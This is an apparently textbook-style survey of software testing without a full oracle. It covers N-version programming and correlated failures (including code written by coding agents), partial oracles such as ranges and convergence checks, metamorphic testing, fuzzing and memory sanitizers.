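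The model is hard to apply in practice because θ is usually unknown. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that everything depends on the variance, which is hard to estimate. The model shows why engineers should not multiply two failure rates, but they can rarely use it to calculate the right number.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another cause of coincident failures, error masking. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any of several conditions is true. If it gets one condition wrong, the mistake affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. That depends on the input, which is the same for every version, so mistakes in different versions tend to become visible on the same inputs, even if they are independent inside the programs. If the other conditions are all false on 1% of inputs, coincident failures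 will be about 100 times as common as independence predicts.

The anti-missile specification contains many conditions of this kind, and Bishop suggests that it may be close to a worst case. This is a good reason not to expect a tenfold excess of coincident failures in every program. But it does not show that programs generally fail independently, because most contain some steps that can hide an error, such as taking the larger of two numbers.

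### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Suppose that one team uses method A and another uses method B, and that these make different inputs difficult. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

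P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose A fails with probability 0.1 on 1% of inputs, B fails with the same probability on a different 1%, and neither fails anywhere else. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million runs, but these versions never fail together.

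There is some evidence that this can happen in practice. Bishop describes a study of programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults caused far more coincident failures than independence predicts, and others caused far fewer. In the most favourable pairs, one program's fault could only turn an output into a 1 and the other's could only turn it into a 0, so the programs were never wrong at the same time. But nobody had planned this, and the researchers discovered it only by measuring the faults. An engineer who knows that negative covariance is possible still can't tell from that alone which two methods will produce it.

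### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and the former UCLA students Michael Lyu, John Kelly and Mark Joseph objected to the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment.

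Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed on average only 0.07% of the time, a lower rate than UCLA had published for its own versions. They added that the most experienced real-time programmer in their study had made several of the same mistakes as other participants. They also found no sign that UCLA's main counterexample, a study of six flight-control programs, had tested for independence. That study's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. The results of a later NASA experiment, which used a development process close to UCLA's, also contradicted independence.

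Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. Bishop, who is more favourable to N-version programming, agrees that engineers cannot assume versions fail independently. The critics had a stronger case when they argued that the development process matters. A single fault appeared in up to four of 27 versions in the Knight–Leveson experiment and up to five of 20 in NASA's. In a later flight-control experiment with 12 versions and stricter procedures, no fault appeared in more than two.

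Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed if most of its versions failed, even if their wrong outputs were all different. Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong result only when the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails when it cannot produce a result, which is right for an aircraft in flight. Joseph's definition suits a tester better, since comparing the versions' outputs still exposes wrong outputs that differ.

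### Hatton's case for diversity without independence

Using several versions can improve reliability even if they don't fail independently. Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions with a majority vote would be more reliable than a single excellent version that cost as much as all three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument using the earlier experiments. In the Knight–Leveson data, an average trio failed about 19 times less often than an average single version. That is a large improvement, though it would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently at the same rates.

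Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual versions improved, but it does not always do so. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst Knight–Leveson versions to imitate a better development process, the advantage did grow, though unevenly. In NASA's data, trios failed between 2 and 64 times less often than single versions, depending on operating conditions, and the advantage tended to be smaller where the single versions were more reliable.

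### Programs written by coding agents

For decades, cost was the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct code, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) therefore repeats the Knight–Leveson experiment with agents in place of students.

The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models across five agent systems and asked each model to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. They ran these 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven versions never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number of coincident failures would have been 115.36, but there were 429 (z = 29.20).

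Most of the errors came from two of the 15 conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, if the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle just wide enough to span the two outer points will usually contain the third.

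Programs in all three languages and from several companies' models contained this mistake. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages in which both versions failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like an error in geometry, like the forgotten 180° case in 1986. Because the conditions are either true or false, a pseudo-oracle that makes the same mistake on the same inputs will not reveal it.

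Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible trios and found that the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a trio. Much of that drop is due to one very bad version, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting is good at removing an isolated bad program like this one, but it was much less effective against the circle mistake. About 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single versions, but the worst trios failed on 419 inputs.

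The experiment covers only one small program with difficult geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), using 12 LLMs, 224 programming-contest problems and five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated voting among the rest. Three-way voting raised the proportion of fully correct results only from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given.

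Mixing models made the most difference. Trios from a single model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, compared with 44% for trios from different models. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, had almost no effect. No combination of models outperformed the best single model, so an engineer who knows which model is best would do better to use it alone. The exact figures may not apply to current systems, because none of the 12 models was among the strongest available in 2026 and the researchers chose problems of medium difficulty.

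Versions that fail on different inputs may still share a misunderstanding. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 partly correct programs that failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged.

### Do language models share errors more generally?

The same pattern appears when models answer questions instead of writing programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different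 companies.

This last result may be compatible with Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models had more distinctive failures, because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong and checked whether the models gave the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed on the same tests more often than chance predicts. Stronger models might share fewer failures but give the same wrong answer more often when they do fail together.

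Some of the apparent agreement on wrong answers may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible explanation for its results, along with misconceptions that models pick up in training. In a small sample of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 and one of Anthropic's Claude models both got 15 wrong and chose the same wrong answer on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict.

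Asking many models does not necessarily help much. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and the correlation of errors between models was 0.59. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent estimates. At ρ = 0.59, 30 estimates are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

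A person and a model may make more independent mistakes than two models would. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents find with those that human maintainers had fixed. The agents' findings overlapped far more with one another than with the maintainers' fixes. When all nine runs of one model found a particular bug, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% for bugs that none of the nine runs had found. This is indirect evidence about writing programs, since people and models could notice different bugs and still make the same ones.

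### What agreement is worth to a tester

The Knight–Leveson data give a rough idea of how many failures a comparison could miss. If a tester had compared version 8 with a randomly chosen one of the 18 Irvine versions, the Irvine version would also have failed, on average, on about 13% of the inputs on which version 8 failed. The comparison would therefore have exposed at least 87% of version 8's failures on average. That is useful, but if the failures had been independent, the figure would have been above 99.9%.

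The result depends heavily on the choice of second program. Eight of the Irvine versions never failed on the same input as version 8, so any one of them would have exposed all 323 of version 8's failures, while version 20 might have exposed none.

The forgotten 180° angle would have caused much less trouble for a tester than for a voting system. One version failed on 231 inputs, and the other failed on 37 of those. A vote between them and a third, correct version would have gone wrong on up to 37 inputs. A tester comparing the two faulty versions would have seen at least 194 disagreements, and after tracing one of them to the missing case, could have checked the other program for the same mistake.

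This works only if the tester investigates disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. Bishop reviews three studies of comparison testing. In the first, the researchers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, and found 31 of 33 known faults. In the other two, the researchers counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified the faulty program, and they found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the voting rule probably explains part of the gap, though the studies also used different programs. In the first study, the researchers also repeated the tests after each repair, which can reveal faults that earlier ones had hidden.

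Disagreement between programs can reveal an error even when nobody is looking for disagreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate software. The team had accepted a wrong translation, and discovered the error only when they tried a second model to save money and got a different result.

A second program is most useful if it uses a different algorithm and, preferably, is written by a different model or by a person. Asking the same model again with a new prompt adds little. Agreement between the programs is weakest as evidence on inputs that most authors find difficult, such as three points almost in a line, so the tester should check some of those against answers worked out by hand.

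## How can an output be rejected without knowing the right answer?

A tester without a second program can still reject some outputs, because people often know something about the correct answer without knowing the answer itself. Weyuker's comptroller rejected $300 this way. Such partial oracles range from rough limits on a single number to equations that link several runs of a program.

### Plausible ranges

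The simplest partial oracle is a range that must contain the correct answer. Weyuker's example is a program that calculates the sine of 42°. A tester who knows only that sines lie between −1 and 1 can reject very little, but a few more facts about the sine curve narrow the range to between 0.6657 and 0.7071. For each fact, the last column of the table gives a wrong output that the earlier facts did not exclude.

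| What the tester knows | Range for sin 42° | A wrong output this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| No sine lies outside −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −12,306, from adding two terms of the sine series with the angle still in degrees |
| Sines are positive between 0° and 180° | 0 to 1 | −0.9165, the sine of 42 radians |
| Sines rise from 0° to 90°, sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° = 0.7071 | 0.5 to 0.7071 | 0.7431, the cosine of 42° |
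| The curve bends downwards, so it lies above the straight line joining its points at 30° and 45° | 0.6657 to 0.7071 | 0.633, from leaving the factorials out of the series |

The final lower limit is the height of that straight line at 42°. Since 42° is four fifths of the way from 30° to 45°, the height is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2071 = 0.6657. The true sine is 0.6691. A program that converts the angle correctly but stops the series after two terms gives 0.6674, which is wrong in the third decimal place but still passes.

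These limits follow from geometry, so they never reject a correct sine, but limits based on experience sometimes reject correct outputs. For example, a tester may reject a correct forecast that a river will rise to five metres because it has never risen above four.

### Properties that every correct output has

Theory often links one output to another. For any angle, sin² + cos² = 1. If the faulty program above gives 0.6674 for the sine and a correct 0.7431 for the cosine, the squares add up to about 0.998, which reveals the error even though the sine is within its valid range.

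But many programs save time by calculating the cosine from the sine, as √(1 − sin²). The squares then add up to 1, apart from rounding, even if the sine is wrong, so the check is worthless. The tester needs to know how the program calculated both numbers. Even if it calculated them separately, a program that treats 42 degrees as 42 radians passes, because the sine and cosine of 42 radians also satisfy the equation. The range check catches that mistake, so the two checks work well together.

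An *invariant* is a property that should hold every time a program reaches a certain point. Programmers can write it into the code as an *assertion*, a condition the computer checks during each run. For a sorting program, one invariant is that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so the tester should also check that the output contains exactly the items in the input. Together, these two properties determine whether the output is correct, but few programs have such a convenient set of properties.

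Software can also propose invariants. Barr and colleagues describe Daikon, a tool that starts with a collection of possible properties, runs the program on many inputs and discards every property that some run violates. The remaining properties may be true only of the inputs it tried. If the program is faulty, they may also describe the fault. Human reviewers can miss these errors. In an experiment by Staats and colleagues, people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

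### Checking how an error shrinks

A tester who doesn't know the correct answer can sometimes detect a wrong one by checking how quickly an error shrinks. Many scientific programs calculate a function f together with its derivative f′, the rate at which f changes. By Taylor's theorem, f(x + h) differs from f(x) + h·f′(x) by an amount roughly proportional to h² when h is small, so halving h should divide the difference by about four. If the derivative is wrong, an error proportional to h remains, and halving h only halves the difference.

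Take f(x) = x³ at x = 2, where the derivative is 12. A tester can check the program's derivative d by measuring the difference between f(2 + h) and the linear estimate f(2) + dh. If d is correct, halving h cuts the difference to about a quarter, from 0.000601 at h = 0.01 to 0.000150 at h = 0.005. If the program gives 11, the difference falls only by about half, from 0.0106 to 0.0052. The tester can therefore reject 11 without knowing that 12 is right. However, the check uses the program's own f, so it passes a program that correctly differentiates the wrong function.

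Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0 can be checked in a similar way, by how quickly it converges. It repeatedly replaces a guess x with x − f(x)/f′(x), and near most solutions the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step. For x² − 2 = 0 and a first guess of 1.5, the next three guesses are correct to two, five and eleven decimal places. If a programmer writes the derivative as 3x instead of 2x, the program still reaches √2, but each step only reduces the error to about a third of its previous value. A tester can notice this slow convergence even though the final answer is correct. Slow convergence does not always mean a fault, since even a correct program only halves the error at each step for (x − 1)² = 0.

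Rounding can also make a check of this kind fail on a correct program. One series for π is

π = √12 × (1 − 1/(3·3) + 1/(5·3²) − 1/(7·3³) + …)

The terms of the series alternate in sign and shrink, so the running totals should lie alternately above and below π. A tester could use this to check a program that adds up the series. If the program rounds each term to two decimal places, the first five totals are 3.46, 3.08, 3.16, 3.14 and 3.14. π should be greater than the fourth total and less than the fifth, which is impossible because they are equal. The formula is right, and rounding alone causes the contradiction. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, the same problem appears at about the thirtieth term. The theorem holds for exact numbers, so a tester who applies it to rounded ones needs a tolerance.

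### Backward error

A tester who does not know the right answer cannot measure how far an inexact answer is from it. Numerical analysts instead calculate the inexact answer's *backward error*, which is how much the problem would have to change for that answer to be exactly right.

Suppose a program solves x² = 2 and returns 1.4142. Squaring that gives 1.99996164, so 1.4142 exactly solves a problem in which the 2 is smaller by about 0.00004. If the 2 came from a measurement accurate to 1%, no program could give the user a meaningfully better answer.

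A small backward error does not guarantee that an answer is close to the right one. Consider these two equations:

- x + y = 2
- x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. But x = 2, y = 0 satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001. A tester who accepts backward errors of that size will accept an answer that is wrong by 1 in both unknowns. The tester might reasonably attribute the error to the equations, since a tiny change in them moves the solution so far, but the user still needs to know that the answer is unreliable.

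Even an answer with no backward error can come from a faulty program. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a program for solving three equations in three unknowns. At each stage it should find the largest available coefficient in a column, but it doesn't reset its record of the largest one when it moves to the next column. For one set of equations it returns the exact solution, (0, 0, ⅓), but it fails when the tester swaps two of the equations, even though the swap cannot change the solution.

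### Metamorphic relations

Testers had usually set aside the tests a program passed, since those tests had found no faults. Chen, Cheung and Yiu wanted to use them to construct further tests. In another of their examples, a program searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6. The tester then has it search for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program reports both as missing, because it skips an extra item whenever it moves to the upper half of the list.

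They called this method *metamorphic testing*. Segura, Fraser and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (2016) that testers of numerical programs had already used equations relating separate runs. Metamorphic testing extended the idea to relations of any kind, including inequalities.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field's first twenty years, give a formal definition. Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to calculate, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f that involves two or more inputs and their outputs:

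R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, where n ≥ 2

The tester chooses some of the inputs, called *source inputs*, by any method, such as random selection. The rest are *follow-up inputs*, which the tester constructs from the source inputs and, if necessary, their outputs. The tester runs P on all the inputs and checks whether the inputs and outputs satisfy R.

A range such as −1 ≤ sin x ≤ 1 concerns only one input, so it is not a metamorphic relation. In route planning, a metamorphic relation can use an output to build the follow-up inputs. If the shortest path from A to B passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the shortest distance from A to B.

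A relation that is true of f never rejects a correct set of outputs, provided the tester allows for rounding. In the terms of the first section, it is complete, but it is rarely sound, because a program can satisfy it with wrong outputs. If a route planner reports every distance 10% too short, it still gives the same distance from A to B as from B to A, and the distances for the parts of a route still add up to the total. The tester is in effect using the program as its own pseudo-oracle, so an error that affects both runs in the same way cancels out.

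### What gets through

Barr and colleagues use the exponential function, f(x) = eˣ, as an example. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program p that computes f should give p(0.3) × p(−0.3) = 1. The source input is 0.3 and the follow-up input is −0.3.

A program that mistakenly calculates 2ˣ also passes, because 2ᵃ · 2⁻ᵃ = 1. So does a program that always returns 1. The tester can reject both by also checking that p(a + 1) = e · p(a), where e is about 2.718. Adding 1 to the input only doubles 2ˣ and leaves the constant 1 unchanged.

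Suppose the program rounds its input to the nearest whole number before computing the exponential. It gives 1 for both 0.3 and −0.3, which satisfies the original relation, and e for 1.3, which satisfies the added one. But e⁰·³ is about 1.35. The program is wrong on almost every input, yet its outputs satisfy both relations except at exact halves. The relation p(a + b) = p(a) · p(b) exposes the fault. With a = b = 0.3, the left side is e and the right side is 1.

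| Program | p(a) · p(−a) = 1 | p(a + 1) = e · p(a) | p(a + b) = p(a) · p(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 2ˣ | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Always returns 1 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Rounds x first | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Always returns 0 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

No single relation in the table rejects all four programs, but together the three relations do. eˣ is the only function that satisfies all three for every fraction, and the numbers a computer stores are fractions. It is unusual for so few relations to single out one function. Chen and colleagues note in their 2018 review that a function normally has far too many necessary properties to list, and that even a complete list might not amount to an oracle. Even for eˣ, the tester can try only some inputs, so a program that goes wrong only above 50 will pass if nobody tries a number that large.

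### Search engines, compilers and programs with random behaviour

A metamorphic relation can be an inequality rather than an equation. For a search engine, adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues tried this on Google, which gave about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". The relation held, but it would also hold for a faulty engine that always returned no results. Google's count is approximate, so a small violation would have been weak evidence of a fault.

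Search engines do violate relations like these. Barr and colleagues report that the advanced search in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, failed to find a paper that the general search found with the same words. Either search alone would have left a user unsure whether the library held the paper.

The most striking results come from testing compilers. Le and colleagues took a C program and deleted statements that it did not execute on a given input. The shortened program should produce the same output on that input, so any difference points to a fault in the compiler. According to the 2018 review, this relation revealed over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM. Unlike the comparisons made with Csmith, it needs only one compiler. The choice of relation matters a great deal, since an earlier team using different relations had found only one fault in GCC and one in another compiler.

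Some programs use random numbers and give a different output each time. Guderlei and Mayer proposed testing these programs by comparing many runs, rather than expecting two runs to match. For example, in a simulation of a shop queue, doubling both the gaps between customers and the time each customer takes to serve should double the average wait. The tester runs the simulation perhaps 1,000 times with each set of times, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the ratio of the two average waits differs from 2 by more than chance would explain.

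This causes false alarms even when the relation is true. With the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests of a correct program will raise about five. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes small faults harder to detect, unless the tester runs the program more times. Segura and colleagues report that Murphy and colleagues found faults in a healthcare simulation with this method.

### How many faults do relations catch?

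Researchers measure the power of relations by planting faults in a program and counting how many the relations reveal. *How Effectively Does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) used this method on five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. A tool made 4,733 faulty copies, each with one small change, such as a different arithmetic operator. The unchanged program served as a full oracle, because the researchers could compare any faulty copy's output with the original's.

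Students with no experience of metamorphic testing received three hours of training and then had 90 minutes per program to think of relations. After the trainers removed the false ones, 99 remained. The researchers scored each set of relations on a scale where 0 means it revealed no more faulty copies than watching for crashes, and 1 means it revealed as many as the full oracle. Each method could use up to 1,000 test inputs.

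| Program | Faulty copies | Relations | Score with all relations | Relations needed, on average, to score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifying a state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a set | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Scores above 1 are possible because the follow-up inputs sometimes triggered faults that the oracle's random inputs had not. Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own, and 14 scored below 0.1. The students' relations also revealed three real faults in the original programs, which the researchers corrected before the main experiment.

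This is strong evidence that a few varied relations can replace an oracle for small programs with a clear mathematical purpose, but much weaker evidence about large programs or about mistakes bigger than a changed operator. A tester who misunderstands what a program should do may write relations that match the misunderstanding. The experiment excluded this possibility by giving everyone a carefully checked specification.

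An earlier experiment produced lower figures. In *An Experimental Study to Compare the Use of Metamorphic Testing*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2009) asked 38 graduate students to test three Java programs using both metamorphic relations and assertions. On average, one student's relations revealed 59% to 63% of the seeded faults, depending on the program, compared with 37% to 40% for assertions. Combined, the students' relations revealed 83% to 98% of the faults, and their assertions 63% to 81%. Metamorphic testing took a median of 2.5 to 4 hours per program, compared with 1.5 to 2 hours for assertions.

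The test inputs probably explain part of the gap between the studies. Zhang's students used only about 20 per program on average. Their score was also defined differently, as the share of all detectable faults, and crashes counted toward it.

The quality of the relations mattered more than the number of inputs. One of Zhang's programs finds where a pattern first appears in a text. Four students used only the relation that adding words to the end of the text does not change this position. They never caught more than 60% of the faults, however many inputs they tried. Other students caught over 80% with four source inputs, using relations based on cutting the text in two and searching the parts.

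A likely reason is that the program does almost the same work when extra words follow the match, so a fault tends to affect both runs equally. This fits a study of 83 faulty programs in Segura and colleagues' survey, in which relations revealed faults better when the source and follow-up runs differed more in their routes through the code. As with choosing a second program, agreement between two calculations is stronger evidence when they have less in common.

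### Who finds the relations, and what if one is false?

People have written most metamorphic relations by hand, and they make mistakes. Liu and colleagues' students proposed 99 true relations and 11 false ones. Their trainers could usually spot a false one in under a minute, but the trainers knew the specifications very well.

Even specialists can misstate a metamorphic relation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate such relations with sin(π − x) = −sin x, where the minus sign is a misprint. At x = π/2, sin(π − x) and sin x are both 1, so a tester who copied the relation would reject every correct sine program.

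In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted faults in the code that checked the relations. The average share of faulty programs that failed a test rose from 59–72% to 91–95%. The researchers found this encouraging, because testers would still notice that something was wrong, but they acknowledge that some of the failures were false alarms. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the oracle was better. A relation that no program could satisfy would reject every faulty program, but it would be useless because it would reject every correct one too.

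Researchers have tried to automate the search for relations. Kanewala and Bieman trained a model to predict which of three standard types of relation a numerical program should satisfy, based on the structure of its code. Checking the predicted relations revealed 655 of 988 seeded faults (66%). Another team, also led by a Zhang, ran mathematical functions many times and searched for equations that fitted the results, such as cos 2x = 2cos² x − 1. They found hundreds of relations for 189 functions. A tool called KABU, which also works from a program's behaviour, found a greater number of likely relations in two sample programs than 23 trained students did.

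Relations inferred from runs have the same weakness as Daikon's invariants. If the program is faulty, the tool may report the faulty behavior as a rule. Segura and colleagues therefore call such relations "likely" until an expert confirms them. They are safer for comparing a new release with an old one, where the tester wants to know what has changed.

Language models can work from descriptions of what a program should do, which avoids copying the program's faults. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In some, models generate metamorphic relations from requirements, documentation or source code, write the code that transforms the inputs, and run the tests. Relations generated from source code can still treat a fault as intended behaviour, and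 those generated from documentation can repeat its errors.

Testers also use metamorphic relations on language models, but these relations are often less certain than mathematical ones. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. If the program instead gave ratings of one to five stars, the correct rating might well change.

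*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 violations of metamorphic relations. On average, 62% were real faults and the rest were false alarms. The most common cause of false alarms was the step that altered the input. Others arose because a question had several right answers. David Bowie, for instance, can be correctly described as either the singer or the author of "Space Oddity". Tests with labelled answers found more faults overall, but the relations needed no labels and found some faults that those tests had missed. An expert can approve a relation about sines once, but a relation about sentences may hold for most sentences and fail for others, so someone has to examine the individual violations.

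## What do crashes and other obvious faults reveal without a specification?

An *implicit oracle*, as Barr and colleagues define it, relies only on general knowledge about programs, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always an error. Unlike the checks on sines, routes and search results, it requires no knowledge of the task, so a tester can use the same check on a payroll program and a river-forecasting program.

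Implicit oracles can detect several kinds of fault:

| Fault | What goes wrong | How a tester or tool notices |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The program stops abnormally | The operating system reports it |
| Hang | The program runs on without finishing or responding | A time limit expires |
| Deadlock | Two parts of the program each wait for the other | A tool finds the circle of waiting parts |
| Data race | Two parts use the same memory, at least one of them changes it, and nothing fixes the order | A tool records who used the memory and when |
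| Memory error | The program reads or writes memory it has no right to use | A tool checks each access |
| Memory leak | The program keeps memory it can no longer reach | A tool searches for unreachable memory |

Behaviour that is abnormal in one program may be normal in another. Barr and colleagues point out that a crash can be the desired result, as in a system built to find crashes. Hangs are often hard to judge, because a tester who stops a program after an hour cannot tell whether it was stuck or just slow. A search for large primes, for example, may need weeks.

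An implicit oracle seldom rejects a correct output, so it is nearly complete. But it is far from sound, since it passes an addition routine that returns 5 for 2+2 as long as the routine doesn't crash.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many random or randomly altered inputs and watching for obvious faults. The technique takes its name from a program that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) described in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had logged in to a computer over a phone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, and several standard programs crashed.

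To find out how common this was, the researchers wrote "fuzz", a program that generates streams of random characters. They fed streams of up to 100,000 characters to 88 utility programs, including text editors, compilers and a mail program. They used seven versions of UNIX, but tried only one program on one of them. On each of the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. IBM's version had gone through commercial product testing, yet 12 of the 49 programs tested on it failed.

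Many of the crashes came from programs that stored input without checking whether it would fit. A sorting utility, for example, set aside 50 characters for each word but put no limit on the length of the words it read. The Internet worm, an early self-spreading program, had exploited the same kind of mistake as one of its ways of breaking into computers.

A stranger fault involved the UNIX shell command "!o%8f", which repeats the last command that began with "o%8f". When the shell found no such command, it included "o%8f" in an error message. The printing routine then interpreted "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but no number had been supplied, and the shell crashed. A tester choosing inputs by hand would be unlikely to try this command.

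Miller and colleagues counted a test as passed if the program ended normally, whatever it printed. A program that ignored its input and exited normally at once would therefore have passed every test. They also said they could not estimate how many faults remained in any program.

### Making silent memory errors visible

Some of the faults in the UNIX study crashed one machine but not another. When a program tried to read from address zero, usually because it had no valid address, a Sun 4 computer stopped it immediately, while a VAX let it read whatever was stored there and carry on. An oracle that checks only for crashes can miss such a fault on the VAX.

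*Sanitizers* are tools that make faults like this visible by adding checks to a program. A widely used one is the subject of a paper by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*. It keeps a record, known as shadow memory, of which bytes the program may use. Each shadow byte describes eight ordinary bytes:

- 0 means that the program may use all eight.
- A number k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k.
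- A negative number means that it may use none of them.

Before each read or write, the added code looks up the shadow byte. If the access is not allowed, the code stops the program and reports the location. AddressSanitizer also puts forbidden areas, called "redzones", around each block of memory. When the program frees a block, the tool marks it as forbidden and temporarily prevents its reuse.

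For example, a 10-byte array has shadow bytes 0 and 2, because the program may use all of the first eight bytes but only two of the next eight. If the programmer miscounts and the program tries to read an eleventh byte, that byte is third in the second group, so the check fails and the program stops. Without the sanitizer, the program would probably have read a meaningless value and continued.

AddressSanitizer's checks slowed a set of benchmark programs by 73% on average and increased memory use 3.4 times. According to LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, programs typically take twice as long to run with the tool. It found over 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium web browser.

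AddressSanitizer still misses some memory errors. An access far past the end of an array may skip the redzone and land in another block that the program is allowed to use. The tool may also miss the use of a freed block if the program has since freed so much other memory that the block is available for reuse. False alarms are rare, but they can occur when low-level code deliberately reads forbidden memory. Serebryany and colleagues had to exempt one function in Chromium for this reason.

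### One rule for every input

Most specifications link particular inputs to particular outputs, so a tester has to know what an input means before judging the result. An implicit oracle usually applies the same rule to every input. For example, an editor should never use memory that isn't allocated to it, even when the text it is given is nonsense. Miller's group could therefore test with random input, whereas the researchers who compared C compilers had to generate programs with exactly one correct result.

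This makes fuzzing easy to apply to very large programs. Donaldson (2026) worked mainly on mathematical proofs of software correctness for about 12 years, then switched to fuzzing after finding that it readily exposed real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison page on the original project, testers can also automate most of the work and compare results across applications and operating systems.

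Fuzzing is harder when a program accepts only highly structured input, as McKeeman's group found with compilers. Donaldson also notes that finding faults other than crashes requires a more sophisticated oracle, such as a metamorphic relation, and some understanding of what the program should do.

### Crashes in a verifier

Verifiers are programs too, so they can also be fuzzed. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman, 2026) presents AValAnCHE, a fuzzer for VerCors. A VerCors user writes a program and specifies what its parts should do, and VerCors tries to prove that the program always does it. VerCors first translates the program and its specifications for another tool, Viper, which sets up the proof and passes it to an automatic prover. AValAnCHE looks for crashes during this translation.

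The fuzzer repeatedly generates an input, runs VerCors and records any crash. One fault can make VerCors crash on thousands of inputs, so AValAnCHE compares the chain of function calls that led to each crash and treats crashes with identical chains as duplicates.

The researchers compared several ways of generating inputs, giving each five minutes. Random changes guided only by code coverage found no bugs, because VerCors rejected most of the inputs as soon as it tried to parse them. Inputs built from the programming language's grammar got much further and exposed several faults. A third generator, whose programs also passed VerCors's type checks, immediately reached a large part of the code but little more after that.

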